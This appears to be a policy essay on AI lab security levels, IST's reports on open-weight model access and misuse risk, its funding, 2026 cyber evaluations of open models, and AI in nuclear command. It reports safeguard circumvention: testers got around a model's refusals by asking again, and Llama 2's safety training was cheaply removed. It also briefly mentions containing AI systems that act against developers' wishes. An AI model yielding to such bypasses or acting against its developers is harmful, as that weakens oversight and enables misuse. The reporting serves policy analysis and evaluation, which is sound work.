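Some of RAND's experts doubted that the highest level was worth attempting, either because they thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker or because they thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The second view has some historical support. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* notes that China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property and had strong reason to guard it.

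Protection can be useful without being perfect. Even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most elaborate operations, according to RAND, so a laboratory that only such an operation can break into faces far fewer attacks that could succeed. Nevo, who wants a national effort to reach SL5, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help less well-funded attackers too.

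The more practical objection is that research would slow down. Engineers could not write and test code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and every program would need testing and a digital signature before it went in. Enclaves at different sites could not connect to each other directly, so a company that trains one model across several data centres might have to carry encrypted drives between them, perhaps daily. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

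The task force tries to limit the damage by allowing faster experimentation on the larger isolated network, outside the enclaves. RAND similarly argues that more people can safely work with a model if the interface prevents them from copying it. Both ideas should help, though neither restores the freedom that researchers have now. The six-month option lets a company put off the daily inconvenience until it has a model that justifies it. It reduces the expense much less, because the buildings and special chips have to come first. Companies in close competition have an obvious reason to let someone else go first, and IST itself thinks that reaching SL5 without losing competitiveness would take "unprecedented coordination".

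Staff with the most sensitive jobs would also have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions after leaving. The task force has not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois permit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity even more when it covers research ideas, which spread through conversation and can be small enough to remember. A laboratory that protected its weights could still lose the methods that produced them. Those methods are valuable to a rival because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

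Strict security could also concentrate power. If a small group of cleared employees controls access to the most capable models, outsiders and most of the company's staff will find it harder to learn how the company uses them. Requiring two people to approve sensitive operations stops one person from acting alone, but it does not restrain the company's leadership as a whole. Version 0.1 lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the task force lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. Government accreditation would be a stronger check on the company, but it would give the state more influence over who may work on advanced AI.

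The case for SL5 is strongest for the few models whose theft would do serious harm. RAND limits its recommendations to models whose weights are critical to protect, which excludes those already released for anyone to download. The task force also expects many of the same barriers to help contain AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

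## IST's work on open models and nuclear command, and who paid for it

Although Open Philanthropy funds a lot of work on AI risk, IST credits other donors in its reports on its better-known projects, which cover openly released AI models and AI in nuclear command.

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) acknowledges only one funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which supports AI and data science projects meant to benefit the public. Its sequel, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), acknowledges McGovern and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. IST also credits McGovern for this work in *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024). McGovern renewed its support in March 2025. The new money was for studying AI systems that make decisions without a person involved, according to IST's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST's AI Risk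 Reduction* (2025).

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) acknowledges funding from Longview Philanthropy. Longview gave more in December 2025, the same month the Carnegie Corporation of New York made IST a 24-month grant for a training programme on AI and nuclear policy. The Carnegie Corporation is a foundation, separate from the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded in April 2025.

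None of these three reports names Open Philanthropy. That doesn't rule out help from unrestricted money, but Open Philanthropy's only published grant to IST is for work on export controls, and both reports on open models came out before that grant.

### The access matrix

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In early 2023 these models were becoming controversial. Meta released its LLaMA model in February to researchers who applied for it, and within weeks someone leaked the weights online. In July Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use as well. Some employees of Google and OpenAI called open access to advanced models dangerous, while Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called his competitors' secrecy a "huge mistake".

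Brammer thought that "open" and "closed" were too crude for this argument, since a developer can share some parts of a model and withhold others. Over six months IST held closed meetings of a working group, interviewed experts, and surveyed people from AI laboratories, think tanks, governments and universities. The report names 15 contributors, and others chose to stay anonymous. Drawing on earlier research by Irene Solaiman and others, Brammer set out seven levels of access:

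- Level 0, fully closed: only the developer can use the model
- Level 1, paper publication: the developer describes the model in a technical paper
- Level 2, query access: outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers
- Level 3, modular access: outsiders can also examine some of the model's components, but cannot alter it
- Level 4, gated download: users register or accept terms before downloading the model
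- Level 5, ungated download: anyone can download the model, though the developer may withhold some components
- Level 6, fully open: anyone can download every component

The working group then rated six kinds of risk at each level. One is a "race to the bottom", in which companies neglect safety to keep up with competitors. Another is capability overhang, in which a model has abilities its developer did not foresee. A third is compliance failure, in which the rules and safeguards that govern a model's use break down. The other three are malicious use, loss of human control over decisions, and the reinforcement of social bias.

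| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
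| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The group rated the risk of malicious use at Level 2 as low-medium. A user can try to trick the model into giving forbidden answers, such as instructions for making a bomb. But the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, limit how many each user sends, and cut off anyone who abuses it. At Level 6 the developer can do none of this, and a malicious user can retrain the model. Brammer supports the high rating for Level 6 with an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

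That experiment is good evidence about open weights, but it doesn't fit the matrix well. Llama 2 came with licence terms, which by Brammer's definitions puts it closer to Level 4 than to Level 6, yet its safeguards were still removed. For malicious use, releasing the weights is the decisive step. Registration may discourage some people, but LLaMA's leak showed that it can do little once copies are circulating.

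Compliance failure follows a simpler pattern. The group rated it low wherever the developer hosts the model, medium for gated downloads, medium-high for ungated ones and high for fully open models. The developer cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines or make them obey its terms. This is correct but close to true by definition, because if compliance means that the developer can enforce its rules, it must get worse as the developer gives up control. Readers can therefore infer little from the rating about how much harm follows from losing that control.

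Brammer acknowledges how much the matrix rests on judgment. No study had yet documented an AI system taking humans out of the loop in the sense she meant, so that row is the working group's best estimate. She calls the implications of capability overhang speculative. The matrix leaves out the benefits of openness, which she discusses separately and which include outside scrutiny of models and more competition for the few leading companies. She argues that some of these benefits are available through more limited access, and that a developer cannot take back a full release.

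### Measures at each stage

The first report identified risks, and the second covered how to reduce them. Kangeter divided a model's life into seven stages and, with the working group, proposed measures against malicious use at each.

| Stage | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Disclose where training data came from; remove suspicious data |
| Model architecture | Share secure development practices; require leading laboratories to guard against theft |
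| Training and evaluation | Audit security; pay people who find flaws; have testers try to misuse the model |
| Deployment | Watch the running model for intrusion and misuse |
| Application | Require human oversight in high-risk uses; restrict what the model can be used for |
| User interaction | Prosecute criminal use under existing law |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Offer confidential, well-publicised ways to report misuse |

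The list includes legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers at three of the stages. Most of its measures are ordinary good practice, and the report is more useful on which ones still work once a model is open. Kangeter accepts that a developer will struggle to restrict the use of a model that anyone can download and modify, so he recommends concentrating on the early stages, with careful data collection and testing before release.

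This is sensible, but it is harder to know what to do when the testers find something dangerous. Developers often respond by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but the Llama 2 experiment showed that a user can undo that training cheaply. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a more lasting safeguard, but some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are hard to separate from useful ones. The remaining option is to withhold the weights, and Kangeter sets no threshold for doing so.

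In March 2025 IST tried to get these ideas into government guidance by submitting parts of Kangeter's report to NIST, which was drafting guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. In its comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), IST also asked NIST to add a practice for evaluating how well efforts to find and prevent misuse work, something neither of IST's own reports had tried to measure.

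### Risk compared with what

Two months after Brammer's report, 25 researchers questioned how people were arguing about open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond the harm people can already do with closed models, web search or older software. An open model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

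Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next presents evidence that open models increase the risk, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to demonstrate added risk, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

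In one worked example, automated searching for software flaws, open models added little risk because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the new models too. In the other, making fake sexual images of real people, open models added considerable risk because users could adapt an image model to a particular victim and run it on an ordinary laptop, and nobody had a good defence.

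IST's matrix addresses only part of this challenge. It covers every level from closed to open, so it compares open models with closed ones, but not with older tools. Brammer explicitly left the balance between attack and defence for another project. She also put fraud, disinformation, attacks on infrastructure and war between states into a single row. If the answers for software flaws and sexual images are opposite, a single rating for all malicious use cannot be right for both. The ratings are also only a ranking, so nobody can say how much worse "high" is than "medium-high", or whether the difference outweighs the benefits.

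More expert meetings would not have fixed this, because marginal risk is partly a factual question that requires experiments and records of actual misuse. Kangeter's report includes some records of misuse, but not all of them involve open models. In one case, groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel used OpenAI's closed models to write social media comments and invent biographies for fake accounts. OpenAI could report on the groups because it hosted the models, which is an advantage of closed models, but keeping the models closed had not prevented the misuse.

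Kapoor and colleagues' argument also has limits. Several of them worked for organisations that release or promote open technology, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and acknowledge that their method cannot handle dangers nobody has thought of. The method also doesn't cover how to weigh risks against benefits when deciding on a release. The lack of evidence for added risk in early 2024 justified more research, but gave only weak grounds for expecting later models to be safe.

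### Open models in 2026

Open models are now far more capable than those IST examined. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its general capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

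In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

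Safeguards barely hindered the testers. When another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, they got it to comply by asking again a few times. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

In October, Epoch AI ran a more realistic test of an attack, using published fixes for flaws in Firefox. These fixes become public before the updated browser reaches users. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's report, says that the open model GLM 5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Skilled attackers could already build attacks from published fixes, so the added risk comes from the low price and the larger number of people who could do it.

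Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated flaw-finding as low, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Epoch AI's result casts doubt on that assumption because attackers act faster than systems are updated. This weakens Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion but supports their method. AISI treats the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to repair their systems using the best closed models.

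The results also support IST's general view that open release makes misuse easier to carry out and harder to stop. But they show that the matrix doesn't account for how capable a model is. Llama 2 and GLM 5.3 would get much the same rating for malicious use, although only GLM 5.3 can write a working browser attack for the price of a laptop.

It is harder to tell how widely people use open models, because developers cannot count use on other people's machines. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the famous DeepSeek R1 of January 2025 did almost no economically valuable work. By August 2026 they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. That means people would lose more if open models were restricted, but also that releasing them is riskier.

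*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and finds no widely adopted standard for when a developer may release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. Brammer's levels would be useful in such a scheme for describing the release options, with tests of each model replacing the fixed ratings.

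### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems leaders use to learn of attacks and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. IST published a report on AI in these systems in February 2023 and held a workshop on it in Washington in April 2025. Two introductory papers followed. The first, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), covers the subsystems for warning, decision support and targeting. The second, by Mishra and Reiner, explains which kinds of AI already have a role.

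Nuclear command has used automation for decades. Early-warning systems use fixed rules to recognise a missile launch from satellite and radar data, calculate the missile's path, and pass the result to a person to confirm. Newer software combines more sources, such as Pathfinder, used at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, which merges data from over 300 sensors that used to belong to separate systems. Image recognition can look for mobile launchers in satellite photographs, and language software can search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension.

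In decision support, AI could estimate the likelihood of different scenarios and show commanders how uncertain each estimate is. In communications, it could predict equipment failures, direct information to the people who need it and detect intruders on the network. Mishra and Reiner think leaders might get a fuller picture sooner and critical equipment might break down less often.

Mishra and Reiner also list reasons for caution. An enemy could feed an AI system misleading data or attack it directly. Military training data is scarce compared with commercial data, and engineers do not yet know how to make AI reliable when communications are failing, as they might in a nuclear war. Planners have traditionally preferred software that always gives the same output for the same input, because they can check it in advance. Mishra and Reiner put "expert systems" in this category, but also say they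 improve with experience. They should have drawn this distinction more carefully, because a system that keeps learning may later behave differently than it did in testing.

Speed is the hardest benefit to judge. Mishra and Reiner list shorter decision times among the benefits of expert systems. A few months later, in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), IST warned that AI was speeding up decision support in ways that increase the risk of escalation. Both can be true, because faster analysis helps if it leaves a president more time to think but is dangerous if each side feels it must act as quickly as the other side's machines.

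The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner welcome human control but ask what responsible oversight would involve. A president with a few minutes to decide may see only what the software has selected and summarised. In that case, the president would still make the final choice but would have no practical way to check the information behind it.

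IST drew three main lessons from the April workshop. Poor transparency, weak human control and disagreement over definitions make miscalculation more likely. Officials and engineers need war games that test AI decision tools under pressure. No credible method exists for certifying AI in military systems, least of all nuclear ones.

Its recommendations follow from these. IST wants nuclear operators to keep meaningful control, governments to agree on norms and codes of conduct, and developers to have standards for testing. It also wants more contact between experts from the nuclear-armed states. It planned four working groups to work out the details, covering competition between states, views from other countries, technical trends, and norms and governance. The recommendations are still aims more than finished proposals. The IST papers on NC3 explain the systems well but do not specify, for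 example, how often a warning tool may fail before a government should refuse to use it.

### The Carnegie programme and the Stanford grant

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* describes a grant for an "Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator" that will train 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year, but doesn't give the amount. Participants will attend intensive courses in Silicon Valley and carry out research projects with mentors from both fields. Carnegie argues that most nuclear experts outside government do not know enough about AI to judge how it will affect deterrence and arms control. Carnegie had funded IST before Open Philanthropy made its chip grant, supporting a 14-month study of how new technology affects nuclear stability from June 2021.

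Open Philanthropy has paid for research on AI and strategic stability, but at Stanford University. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* lists a grant of $365,361 to the Stanford centre (CISAC) to study hypothetical scenarios. The entry is undated, but its text places the grant after earlier support in September 2020. The amount is provisional because Longterm Wiki also notes that the entry failed a check against its source. If the amount is right, Open Philanthropy gave CISAC about 50% more for this research than it gave IST for export controls.
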